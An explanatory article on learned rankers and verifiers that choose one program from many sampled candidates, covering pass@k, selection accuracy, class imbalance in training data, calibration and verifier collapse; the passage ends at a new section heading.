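# Learned rankers for code generation: choosing one program from many samples, and when the gain does not transfer

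## What a ranker does and how its gain is measured

A large language model writes a program one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a list of likely ones. If it is given the same programming problem twice, it will usually write two different programs, and one may work while the other fails. Many systems therefore generate dozens or hundreds of programs for a problem and keep one. A learned ranker is a second model that reads the problem and the programs and scores each program, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

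The generator is the model that writes the programs, and a candidate is any program it writes for a given problem. Rankers have several other names, mainly verifier, reward model and critic. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes process verifiers, which grade a solution step by step, from outcome verifiers, which grade only the end result. A ranker that scores finished programs is an outcome verifier.

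### One problem, a hundred programs

Suppose a generator writes 100 candidates for one problem and 4 of them are correct, in the sense that they pass every test in a suite that the examiners hold back for grading. A candidate picked at random is correct 4% of the time. Ten candidates picked at random contain at least one correct program far more often than that, and pass@k is the name for this chance when the number picked is k. The standard formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. With n candidates, c of them correct,

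pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts every possible handful of k candidates and the numerator counts the handfuls with nothing but wrong programs in them.

For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 96/100, or 4%, which is the fraction of programs that are correct. For k = 10 the fraction in the formula reduces to (90 × 89 × 88 × 87) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97), the chance that all four correct programs are among the 90 left undrawn. This is 0.652, so pass@10 is about 35%. Pass@50 is about 94%, and pass@k is 100% from k = 97 onward, because only 96 programs are wrong.

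Chen and colleagues show that their formula is unbiased, whereas the simpler 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which treats the draws as independent, gives estimates that are too low on average. In this example, the simpler formula gives 33.5% for k = 10 instead of 34.8%. They drew 200 candidates per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, then averaged over the problems of the benchmark.

They also interpret pass@k as the score of an oracle that already knows the test results and picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. This interpretation matters more for rankers because, when k equals the size of the pool, pass@k is the highest score any ranker can achieve on that pool. Pass@k is also commonly called coverage.

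### From coverage to the program returned

The user gets one program, so coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, measures how often a ranker could return a correct program. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026), a critical review of how AI studies count success and cost, lists confusing coverage with the accuracy of the returned answer as one of three mismatches that recur across the literature.

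For a ranker the relevant figure is ranked pass@1, the share of problems on which its first choice is correct. (The term follows Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, who sort the candidates by score and ask whether any of the top k passes the tests.) It splits into two factors. Take 200 problems. The generator produces at least one correct candidate on 150 of them, so coverage is 75%. The ranker's first choice is correct on 90. Ranked pass@1 is 90/200, or 45%. Selection accuracy, which counts only the problems that have a correct candidate to find, is 90/150, or 60%. And 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. The identity

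ranked pass@1 = coverage × selection accuracy

holds exactly, because the 150 cancels.

Coverage times selection accuracy no longer equals the success rate if someone averages the two factors separately over problems. Suppose a fresh pool for an easy problem always contains a correct candidate, which the ranker finds 90% of the time, while a pool for a hard problem contains one 20% of the time, and the ranker then finds it 30% of the time. The true success rate is the average of 0.90 and 0.06, or 48%, but multiplying the average coverage (60%) by the average selection accuracy (also 60%) gives 36%. Emadi warns about this error. Calculating selection accuracy over all the pools that contain a correct candidate, as in the 90/150 above, avoids it by giving more weight to the easy problem, which has more such pools.

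The product form also shows why generating more candidates can be a poor use of a budget. In a hypothetical example from Emadi, the budget is 12 units, and each candidate uses one unit and is correct with probability 0.2. One selector uses 0.1 units per candidate and finds a correct program 65% of the time when one is present. The budget then covers ten candidates, so coverage is 89% and the returned program is correct 58% of the time. A better selector uses 0.8 units per candidate and raises the 65% rate to 95%. The budget then covers only six candidates and coverage drops to 74%, but the returned program is correct 70% of the time.

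### The share of the gap closed

Papers usually report a ranker's gain in percentage points over pass@1. Points are hard to compare across problem sets, because the room for improvement differs. Say one ranker lifts accuracy from 20% to 32% on a set where the ceiling is 80%, and another lifts it from 60% to 68% on a set where the ceiling is 70%. The first gain is 12 points and the second is 8. But the 12 points are a fifth of the 60 available, and the 8 points are four fifths of the 10 available. The share of the gap closed makes this visible:

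share of the gap closed = (ranked pass@1 − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

with k the number of candidates ranked. Choosing at random scores 0, a perfect ranker scores 1, and a ranker that does worse than chance scores below 0.

Selection accuracy has a related weakness, which shows clearly in real data. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, drew five candidates per problem from a Qwen3.6 model on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, and applied several selection methods that involved no ranker training to the same pools. The last two columns below follow from Hu's counts over 2,888 pools.

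| How the program was chosen | Correct | Selection accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate, no choice made | 72.3% | 86.0% | 0% |
| Language model from another family or of another size | 74.3% | 88.4% | 17% |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0% | 89.3% | 23% |
| Language model of the same family | 75.8% | 90.2% | 30% |
| The problem's public tests | 80.5% | 95.7% | 69% |
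| Perfect choice | 84.1% | 100% | 100% |

Always taking the first candidate gives a selection accuracy of 86%, because most candidates are correct. A ranker with 90% selection accuracy on this benchmark would close less than a third of the gap to perfect selection, even though 90% sounds excellent. (The difference between 23% and 30% is within the noise.) A net gain also hides the pools where a ranker makes the choice worse. The same-family language model chose a correct candidate in 199 pools where the first was wrong, but an incorrect one in 98 pools where the first was right. The public tests corrected the choice in 235 pools and made it worse in none.

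Because the share is a ratio, it is unstable when the gap is small. On a benchmark of 164 problems with a gap of two points, a single problem changes it by 30 percentage points. The share also depends on the baseline, which varies with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how freely a generator departs from its most likely tokens. Changing the temperature moves pass@1 and coverage in opposite directions. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A pool drawn at high temperature therefore has a lower pass@1, and a ranker can beat that figure by a wide margin without doing better than one sample drawn from the same generator at low temperature.

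*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the success rate after selection. *Verification Trap* (2026) calls the same difference Gap@N. This difference is the gap that remains after selection, in percentage points. *Verification Trap* also measures recovery toward the ceiling as a percentage, but its baseline is an existing selector, while the baseline for the share of the gap closed is a random candidate, so the two percentages are not interchangeable.

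### Scores, labels and loss

In the simplest design, a ranker takes the problem statement followed by one candidate program and outputs a single number. Inala and colleagues, who built an early neural ranker for general Python programs, describe it as a classifier. The network computes a raw number for each of two classes, "correct" and "wrong", and the softmax function converts these into positive probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "correct" is the candidate's score. The system scores each candidate this way, then sorts them by score.

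The network learns such scores from examples with known answers, or labels. For code, the labels come from running each training candidate on the problem's unit tests (short checks that pair an input with the expected output) and marking it correct if it passes them all. These labels are easy to produce and mostly right, but a wrong program can pass a thin test suite (a false positive), and a right one can fail a faulty suite. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the reference solutions of CodeContests, a set of competition problems, against that benchmark's own tests. At least one supposedly correct solution failed on 35 of the 122 problems they could check.

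Training then adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the score is far from the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a score p is −log p if the candidate is correct and −log(1 − p) if it is wrong, with natural logarithms. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the program is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes increase the loss most.

A ranker can have a low loss and still choose badly. In the earlier problem with 4 correct programs in 100, a ranker that gives every candidate a score of 0.04 is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probability matches the observed frequency. Its average loss is 0.17, far better than the 0.69 it would get by scoring everything 0.5, but its identical scores give no basis for choosing a program. A network can lower its loss a good deal just by learning which problems are hard, but this doesn't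 improve ranked pass@1, which depends only on how the ranker orders candidates within each problem.

### Where the method came from

Kulal and colleagues had already used pass@k in 2019, but it became the standard measure with the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, which introduced Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. A fine-tuned version solved 37.7% of the problems in their new HumanEval benchmark with one sample, and 77.5% if an oracle chose among 100. The trained chooser arrived the same year from school mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, drew 100 solutions for each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier to predict the label. At test time they drew 100 new solutions and returned the top-scoring one. A model with 6 billion parameters plus a verifier slightly outperformed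 a fine-tuned model with 175 billion, a boost they equate with a 30-fold increase in size. (They trained on squared error. Swapping in cross-entropy made a negligible difference.)

Three years later, Brown and colleagues took many more samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On mathematics problems, where they had no automatic check, coverage kept rising up to 10,000 samples, while the accuracy of voting and of reward models levelled off at around 100. These results suggested that selection was a bottleneck as well as generation.

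### Choosing without training

Among ranking methods that need no training, using the generator's own confidence takes the least compute. Chen and colleagues returned the candidate with the highest average log-probability per token and got 44.5% on HumanEval, compared with 37.7% for one sample and the 77.5% ceiling. This closes about 17% of the gap between one sample and the ceiling. Choosing by the sum of log-probabilities instead of the average did slightly worse than choosing at random in some cases, plausibly because each additional token lowers the sum, which favors short programs.

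A better method is available for mathematics problems: majority voting, which samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. It works because a hundred solutions produce only a handful of different answers, and correct reasoning tends to reach the same one. Two correct programs, however, can differ in variable names, loop structure or the whole algorithm, so nearly every program text gets a single vote. Hu calls exact voting over code strings "mostly a fallback rule rather than a real selector". Stripping out names and formatting before the vote helps group programs with superficial differences, but programs that use different algorithms are still counted separately.

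The repair is to vote on behaviour. Run all the candidates on the same inputs and compare what they print. No one needs to know the right outputs for this, only some inputs. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, give candidate i the score

S(i) = Σ over other candidates j, Σ over inputs x, of [output of i on x = output of j on x]

where the bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if not. Partial agreement earns partial credit, and candidates that crash drop out beforehand. On LiveCodeBench, with 64 candidates from a small Qwen3 model, the average candidate was correct 30.8% of the time, the vote's choice 41.2%, and the ceiling was 48.9%. That is about 57% of the gap with no training at all, though the inputs came from the benchmark's own test suite and a deployed system would have to invent them.

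The rule for counting agreement seems to matter little. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared three such rules with Gemini models in 18 configurations and found no statistically significant difference between its own rule and either of the others. Good inputs mattered more than the choice of rule. The paper's headline margin is 19 to 52 points over a stricter vote that discards any program with one error. That margin should be read with caution, because the strict vote scored well below the simple policy of returning the first candidate with valid syntax. On the benchmark MBPP+, the best of the three rules gained at most 0.6 points over the simple policy, and in one configuration it lost 1.4. The generators were already correct more than 90% of the time on MBPP+, which left little room for improvement.

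Voting on behaviour fails when the correct programs are outnumbered by wrong ones that behave alike. In the problem with 4 correct programs in 100, the four agree with one another, but if twenty wrong programs share the same misreading of the problem, the vote selects one of the twenty. Jiang and colleagues counted 119 cases in which their method passed over a correct candidate. In 88 of them, the generator's single temperature-zero program was correct.

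Tests with known answers can also filter candidates. Contest problems usually come with a few worked examples, and a program that fails any of them is wrong. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 Codex candidates for each introductory problem in APPS, a large collection of contest and interview problems, and kept only those that passed the three examples in the problem statement. This raised the chance that a random candidate was correct from 4.1% to 22.8%. The ceiling was 25.0%, so the filter closed 89% of the gap. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) combines visible tests with likelihood, returning the most likely program among those that pass, or the most likely overall if none does. When one program was chosen from eight candidates this way, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters matched a single attempt by the 32-billion-parameter version on MBPP+ (77.8% against 77.9%)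 and beat it on three other benchmarks.

### Why train a ranker at all

Given numbers like these, anyone who has good tests and can run the code should start with the tests. The case for a learned ranker depends on how often people lack good tests or can't run the code. Chen and colleagues give the example of autocomplete, where the programmer has typed half a function, there are no tests, and the tool should offer only one suggestion. A model can write its own tests, but in Hu's comparison these closed 23% of the gap, while the public tests closed 69%. Galanti and colleagues likewise found that the main problem with self-written tests on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of more practical programming tasks, was that they could not separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

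Executing the generated code may also be impractical. Inala and colleagues point out that code inside a real project can't run without all its dependencies, and that code under active development is often too incomplete to run. Code that does run may do damage, such as deleting files, so researchers execute generated programs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the host machine or the network. Chen and colleagues had to build one for Codex, with an emulated host and firewall rules, which is easier to do in a research laboratory than in an editor plug-in.

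Developers of a learned ranker need tests and a sandbox to label the training candidates, but its users can rank programs without either. The ranker's judgements carry no guarantee, and Inala and colleagues acknowledge that such a ranker can pass a wrong program and reject a right one.

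## Building the training set when most sampled programs are wrong

A ranker needs examples of both correct and wrong programs, and the easiest way to get them is to sample the generator on problems that already have tests. Most of the sampled programs are wrong, and the correct ones come mainly from easy problems. This concentration on easy problems can harm a ranker more than the surplus of wrong programs, and giving the two labels equal weight corrects only the surplus.

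### From problems to labelled programs

Inala and colleagues built their training set from APPS, which has 5,000 training problems and 5,000 test problems. They set aside 600 of the training problems for validation, which they used to decide when to stop training, and kept every program written for those problems out of the training data. All the programs for a problem have to stay on the same side of the split. A ranker trained on 80 of a problem's 100 candidates and validated on the other 20 could do well by recalling what correct code for that problem looks like, which would not help on a new problem.

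The 600 validation problems include only those that Codex had solved at least once in 100 tries. This selection makes sense because a pool without a correct program can't show whether a ranker chooses well, but it also makes the validation problems easier than the rest. Codex's pass@1 was 26% on the validation problems and 3.8% on the test problems.

Inala and colleagues then sampled 100 programs per problem from each of four generators: Codex, GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) and two sizes of the open model GPT-Neo (1.3 billion and 125 million). They first fine-tuned the open models on APPS, but for at most two passes through the data, because Cobbe and colleagues had warned that longer training makes a generator's samples too alike. They also sampled at high temperatures, 0.8 and 0.9, to get more variety. In *Top Pass*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 200 programs per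 problem, or almost 2.7 million programs for the 13,328 training problems of CodeContests.

Each program then gets its label from the tests. Lyu and colleagues mark a program wrong at its first failed test and skip the rest, which saves much computation when most programs fail. Inala and colleagues also record how each program failed, since these error types can serve as extra labels for the ranker to predict.

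Pooling programs from several generators can help. On the validation problems, a ranker trained only on Codex's programs raised Codex's ranked pass@1 from 26% to 39.6%, and one trained on programs from all four generators raised it to 42.3%. But the pooled set was about four times as large. When Inala and colleagues trained on a random quarter of each generator's programs, a mixture about as large as the Codex-only set, ranked pass@1 was 39.1%. The gain from pooling probably came more from the extra programs than from their variety.

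The same procedure takes far more work for coding agents, which repair real software over many steps. Each candidate is a trajectory, the complete record of what the agent did, together with the patch it produced. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 400,000 trajectories. Many failed to solve their task, and some were incomplete or contained faulty tool calls, which left about 100,000 usable for training. The labels came from tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed.

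### The surplus of wrong programs

These are the training programs that Inala and colleagues obtained. The last two columns follow from their counts.

| Generator | Correct | Ran but gave wrong output | Crashed, timed out or would not run | Share correct | Wrong programs per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70,000 | 180,000 | 140,000 | 18% | 4.6 |
| GPT-J | 20,000 | 210,000 | 150,000 | 5% | 18 |
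| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 10,000 | 170,000 | 200,000 | 3% | 37 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 10,000 | 150,000 | 220,000 | 3% | 37 |

The ratios in the last two rows are rough because the published counts are rounded. A ranker that called every program wrong would be useless, yet it would be right for 82% of Codex's programs and 97% of those from either GPT-Neo model. Weaker generators also make cruder mistakes. Execution errors occur in 36% of Codex's programs and 58% of those from the smallest GPT-Neo.

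The standard countermeasure, which Inala and colleagues adopted, is to use class weights. Training multiplies each program's loss by a number that depends only on its label. They don't give their formula, but a common one for two labels is

weight of a label = N / (2 × number of programs with that label)

where N is the number of programs in total. Codex's 390,000 programs include 70,000 correct and 320,000 wrong ones, so a correct program gets a weight of 390 / (2 × 70), or about 2.8, and a wrong one gets 390 / (2 × 320), or about 0.6. Each label then has a total weight of 195,000. For GPT-Neo 125M the weights are 19 and 0.51.

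A developer can instead resample the data. Discarding wrong programs at random until the two labels are equally common removes 250,000 of Codex's 320,000 wrong programs and 360,000 of GPT-Neo 125M's 370,000. Repeating the correct programs keeps all the data, but each of GPT-Neo's correct programs then appears 37 times in every pass through it.

### Why balancing should not change the choice

Balancing the training set between correct and incorrect programs does not change which program an ideal classifier ranks highest.

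Consider a group of programs that the ranker can't tell apart, and let p be the fraction of them that are correct. The ranker has to give them all the same score q. If correct programs have the weight w₊ and wrong ones w₋, the average loss in this group is

−w₊ p log q − w₋ (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the score with the lowest loss:

q / (1 − q) = (w₊ / w₋) × p / (1 − p)

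With equal weights this reduces to q = p, so the ideal score is the true probability. Unequal weights multiply the odds, q / (1 − q), by a constant. In logarithms,

log-odds of q = log-odds of p + log(w₊ / w₋)

For Codex's weights, the constant added to the log-odds is log(320/70), or 1.52. A program with a 10% chance of being correct scores 0.34, one with a 20% chance scores 0.53, and one with a 50% chance scores 0.82. The scores are all too high, but their order is unchanged, so each pool's top-ranked program stays the same. Anyone who needs true probabilities can subtract 1.52 from the log-odds. Random resampling shifts the scores in the same way, because discarding 78% of the wrong programs is equivalent, on average, to giving all of them a weight of 0.22.

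A real network can't give every kind of program its own ideal score, so it has to compromise, and the weights change which compromise has the lowest loss. Suppose a ranker can use only one of two clues, and its training data contain 100 correct and 900 wrong programs. Clue A appears in 50 correct programs and 9 wrong ones. Clue B appears in all 100 correct programs and 360 wrong ones. Without weights, the lowest possible average loss is 0.22 with clue A and 0.24 with clue B, so the ranker learns to use A. With balanced weights, the losses are 0.50 and 0.42, so it learns to use B.

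Clue A is much better for choosing a single program, because 85% of the programs that have it are correct, compared with 22% of those that have clue B. Balancing makes this ranker worse because it raises the penalty for missing correct programs, while a ranker that returns one program needs to find only one correct program in each pool. Balancing can also help. If clue A were absent from most pools, a ranker that relied on it would usually be choosing at random, and clue B might work better.

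Weighting correct programs more heavily can also make training noisy when they are rare. Inala and colleagues trained on batches of 512 programs. For GPT-Neo 125M, an average batch contains about 13 correct programs, each with a weight of 19, so every update depends heavily on which correct programs are in the batch. The weights should matter much less to the result of training if the network is large enough to fit every training label, because its loss is then near zero under any weights. We therefore can't tell from theory alone how class weights affect a real ranker, and Inala and colleagues did not train an unweighted version for comparison.

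### A test with real rankers

Shum and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a ranker several times, keeping the number of trajectories fixed and varying the ratio of correct to wrong ones from 2:1 to 1:8. Each ranker then chose among 32 trajectories for every task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software repair tasks. The trajectories came from two generators, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

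Besides the share of tasks solved after selection, they report two measures of the scores themselves. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn correct candidate scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. To compute expected calibration error, they sort the candidates into ten bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the fraction of its candidates that are correct. The error is the average absolute difference, weighted by the number of candidates in each bin.

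| Correct : wrong in training | Flash: solved | Flash: calibration error | Flash: AUC | Max: solved | Max: calibration error | Max: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 62.0% | 0.080 | 0.805 | 71.0% | 0.121 | 0.755 |
| 1:1 | 60.8% | 0.132 | 0.782 | 70.2% | 0.157 | 0.734 |
| 1:2 | 61.0% | 0.235 | 0.789 | 69.4% | 0.371 | 0.736 |
| 1:4 | 61.6% | 0.185 | 0.789 | 71.8% | 0.299 | 0.742 |
| 1:8 | 60.2% | 0.349 | 0.778 | 70.6% | 0.541 | 0.738 |

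The results fit the theory well. Flash solves 51.6% of the tasks without selection and between 60.2% and 62.0% with it, depending on the ratio of correct to incorrect trajectories. That range amounts to nine tasks out of 500, a difference that the usual test for paired results would find significant only if two rankers had different outcomes on about 20 tasks or fewer. Max solves 67.0% without selection and does best at 1:4, with 71.8%, compared with 71.0% at 2:1. Neither model's results show a trend across the ratios. This is more striking because the total number of trajectories was fixed, so the 1:8 set contained only a sixth as many correct ones as the 2:1 set.

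Calibration error, on the other hand, more than quadruples between 2:1 and 1:8 for both generators. The rise isn't steady, since 1:2 is worse than 1:4 in both cases, which the theory doesn't explain. But the size of the error at 1:8 is about what the theory would suggest. A ranker that knew nothing and gave every trajectory a score of 1/9, the share of correct examples in its training data, would have a calibration error of 0.40 on Flash and 0.56 on Max, simply because about 52% and 67% of their trajectories succeed. The measured errors, 0.349 and 0.541, are not far below. Most of the error at this ratio probably comes from the mismatch in proportions, and a constant correction to the log-odds could remove much of it. (The share of correct programs may change again when the ranker meets new problems, and the constant changes with it.)

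Shum and colleagues conclude that 2:1 is generally the best ratio. For selection alone, their figures hardly support a preference, but they also wanted to use the scores as rewards for training agents, and a reward depends on the size of a score as well as its rank. In an earlier comparison, two rankers improved the solve rate almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training an agent on one ranker's scores went smoothly, but training on the other's collapsed. The ranker used in the collapsed run had about three times the calibration error. It was trained on data with a ratio of 1:4 instead of 2:1, but its data also came from different generators and fewer sources, so the ratio may not be the cause.

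The amount of data seems to have mattered more than the ratio. Rankers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes chose worse as the number of candidates grew, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong trajectory with an unusually high score. Rankers trained on more than 20,000 generally improved as the pool grew. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 trajectories improved selection little but did improve calibration. With 500 trajectories, the calibration error was 0.481, about seven times the error with 100,000.

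### Learning difficulty instead of correctness

The ranker may be learning to tell easy problems from hard ones, whereas the theory above assumes it is learning to tell correct programs from wrong ones.

Correct programs are very unevenly distributed across problems. Inala and colleagues report that Codex solved 24.1% of the 5,000 APPS test problems at least once, so all of its 19,000 correct programs came from about 1,200 problems, an average of 16 each. The other 3,800 problems contributed some 380,000 wrong programs and no correct ones. In a training set with this distribution, the problem statement alone is a strong clue to the label. Programs written for problems with long statements and tight limits on running time are usually wrong, and a ranker can learn that pattern much more easily than it can learn to tell whether a loop ends one step too early.

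Take two problems with 100 candidates each. For the easy one, 90 candidates are correct, and for the hard one, 10 are. Suppose a ranker goes by difficulty alone, giving 0.9 to every candidate for the easy problem and 0.1 to every candidate for the hard one. Now draw one correct and one wrong candidate at random from all 200:

- With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the correct candidate is from the easy problem and the wrong one from the hard problem, so the correct one has the higher score.
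- With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, it is the other way round.
- With the remaining probability of 0.18, both are from the same problem and their scores tie.

The AUC is 0.81 plus half of 0.18, which is 0.90. The scores do just as well on other measures. A threshold of 0.5 classifies 90% of the programs correctly, the calibration error is zero, and the average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for scoring every program 0.5. But all 100 candidates for each problem have the same score, so the choice among them is random. Ranked pass@1 is therefore 50%, the same as pass@1, and the share of the gap closed is zero.

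Class weights can't help here. The two problems together have 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates, so both weights are 1.

This ranker would score 0.5, no better than chance, if the AUC were calculated separately for each problem and then averaged. Shum and colleagues calculated the AUCs in the table above over all 16,000 trajectories from the 500 tasks together, so those figures include whatever their rankers had learned about difficulty. The rankers must have learned more than difficulty, since a pure difficulty score would have left Flash's solve rate at about 52%, but the AUC doesn't show how much more.

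The most direct remedy is to balance the labels within each problem. In the example, a developer could take 10 correct and 10 wrong candidates from each problem. Half of each problem's selected programs would then be correct, so difficulty would no longer predict the label, but 160 of the 200 programs would go unused. Weighting the candidates within each problem balances the labels while keeping every program. If c of a problem's n candidates are correct, each correct one gets the weight n / (2c) and each wrong one n / (2(n − c)). In the hard problem, correct programs get a weight of 5 and wrong ones 0.56, and in the easy problem these weights are reversed. If only one of a problem's 100 programs is correct, it gets a weight of 50, so a maximum weight is sensible.

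Neither method works for a problem whose candidates are all correct or all wrong. Such a pool has no contrast between right and wrong code for the same task, so a ranker trained on it mostly learns how hard the problem is. Many developers drop these pools. Shum and colleagues removed tasks on which no trajectory succeeded, partly because universal failure often indicates unfair tests or an unclear task description. With a weak generator, this can discard much of the data. GPT-Neo 125M wrote no correct program for 76% of the 600 validation problems, even though Codex could solve all of them. A developer who is short of data might keep some of the all-wrong pools, since a ranker can still learn about crashes from the programs that crash.

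Capping the share of correct candidates can also help when easy problems supply most of the examples labeled correct. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained verifiers for mathematics problems and kept only question-solution pairs with an accuracy rate below 60%. This was meant to focus training on correct answers that are in the minority, which majority voting misses. The paper also balanced the labels, so the filter's separate effect is unclear.

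The training objective can also help. The loss in *Top Pass* compares correct and wrong candidates for the same problem, so anything that raises all their scores equally cancels out. Rankers that compare candidates with one another need pools with both correct and wrong programs, because when both programs in a comparison are wrong, there is no correct one to choose.

### When a verifier rejects everything

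The rankers that Shum and colleagues trained chose well even when the training set had eight wrong examples for every correct one, but three wrong examples for every correct one were enough to ruin a verifier trained with a different method.

Some verifiers write a critique of a solution and end with a verdict, "True" or "False". Developers often train them by reinforcement learning. The model writes several critiques of the same solution, each earning a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the better-rewarded critiques more likely. When Yang and colleagues did this with data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong, the verifier quickly shifted toward answering "False" to everything. The problem disappeared when they sampled correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers.

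A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that the verifier can't yet tell correct solutions from wrong ones and answers "True" with probability t regardless. Its expected reward is then

0.25 t + 0.75 (1 − t) = 0.75 − 0.5 t

which grows as t shrinks, so training drives t toward zero. On balanced data the expected reward is 0.5 for every t, and the only way to earn more is to tell the solutions apart. Cross-entropy is more forgiving. A ranker trained with it can match the proportions by scoring everything 0.25, and it still lowers its loss whenever it moves a correct program slightly above a wrong one. A verdict earns nothing for being nearly right.

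Recovery is also difficult. Yang and colleagues used a method that compares the rewards of 16 critiques of the same solution. If all 16 end in "False", they get the same reward, so the comparison provides no training signal.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, observed a similar collapse in a system where a single model both solves mathematics problems and checks the solutions. The system has no answer key, so it treats the most common answer to each question as correct. They first used these labels with an existing training method that makes the model check its answer and revise it if the check fails. The model ended up rejecting nearly all solutions, correct or wrong, and accuracy after revision dropped from around 45% to almost nothing. Pan and colleagues attribute the failure to the correct examples having similar reasoning, while wrong solutions go wrong in many ways. Their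 own version used equal numbers of correct and wrong examples and remained stable. However, it also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show whether balancing prevented the collapse, and the experiment by Yang and colleagues is cleaner evidence.

Pan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for balance. They use approximations that log-odds make unnecessary, so it is simpler in that form. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a solution, ℓ the log-odds of p, and ∇ℓ the change in the network's parameters that would raise ℓ fastest. With m₊ verdicts on a correct solution and m₋ on a wrong one, the average update is proportional to

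m₊ σ₊ ∇ℓ₊ − m₋ σ₋ ∇ℓ₋, where σ = √(p(1 − p))

and the subscripts mark the correct and the wrong solution. If the verifier can't distinguish the two solutions, the terms differ only in their counts, and the update becomes (m₊ − m₋) σ ∇ℓ. This is zero when the counts are equal. When wrong solutions are in the majority, it is a push toward rejecting everything. Once the verifier can distinguish them, balanced data raise the score of the correct solution and lower that of the wrong one, much as if the model were learning from a pair of answers with a known preference. The factor σ is largest when p is 0.5, so the solutions about which the verifier is least certain have the most influence. It vanishes as p approaches zero, which is another way to see why a collapsed verifier stays collapsed.

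*CoVerRL* balances the labels within each question. The model checks the majority answer and a rare answer to the same question equally often, so it can't infer the label from the question's difficulty either. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to compare scientific answers with a reference answer. It also equalised the labels before reinforcement learning, so that the model would not rely on the more common one, but did not test the effect of leaving them unequal. None of these experiments used programs, but the same reward arithmetic applies to code, where wrong examples often outnumber correct ones by more than three to one.

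### Wrong programs with the label "correct"

Removing problems that no candidate solves also removes some faulty test suites. But it leaves in wrong programs that pass their tests, and there are more of these false positives when wrong programs far outnumber correct ones.

If 5% of wrong programs passed the tests and Codex's pool really contained 70,000 correct and 320,000 wrong programs, 16,000 wrong programs would be labelled correct, making up 19% of all programs with that label. For GPT-Neo 125M, with 10,000 correct and 370,000 wrong programs, 18,500 wrong programs would be labelled correct, making up 65% of the programs with that label. Class weights then increase the influence of every program labelled correct, including the false positives.

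Wrong programs that pass weak tests tend to be nearly right. They may fail only on an empty list, or run too slowly on large inputs that the suite doesn't contain. A ranker most needs to place these programs below the correct ones, but in its training data both are labeled "correct". The mislabeling would do less harm if every wrong program had the same 5% chance of passing. Among programs that are correct with probability p, a fraction p + 0.05 (1 − p) would then be labeled "correct". This fraction rises with p, so an ideal ranker would still put the candidates in the right order.

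Lyu and colleagues tested how much such errors hurt by removing some of the tests and relabelling the training programs with the rest. This gave them three training sets, with 30%, 40% and 70% false positives. They trained their own ranker and a plain classifier in the style of Inala and colleagues on each set. Their ranker lost little performance, but the classifier's performance fell until it was only slightly better than using ChatGPT's programs without ranking.

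This is a reason to be cautious about plain classifiers, but the evidence comes from only a few problems. On the CodeContests test set, ChatGPT's pass@1 was 2.9%, and the classifier trained on the original labels reached 6.1%, which is 10 of the 165 problems. Losing nearly all of that gain means losing about five problems.

Lyu and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete. Their loss excludes the correct-labelled programs that the ranker scores lowest, on the theory that many of these are false positives or poor code. On CodeContests, however, they exclude only the bottom 10%. If 70% of the programs labelled correct are wrong, this removes at most one false positive in seven. The rest of the robustness must come from something else, perhaps from comparing programs within a problem.

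Some evidence suggests that a verifier can learn from labels with many errors. When Pan and colleagues began training their smallest model, about a quarter of the majority answers they treated as correct were wrong. The model's accuracy in judging its own solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems still rose from 55.8% to 81.2%. The system discarded questions on which the verifier rejected the majority answer more often than not, so the labels improved as the verifier did. By the end of training, about 88% of them were right. Shum and colleagues likewise expect a large and varied training set to average out the errors that remain after filtering, though they did not test this. For programs, writing more tests for the training problems is a more dependable option.

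## Rankers that score each program on its own

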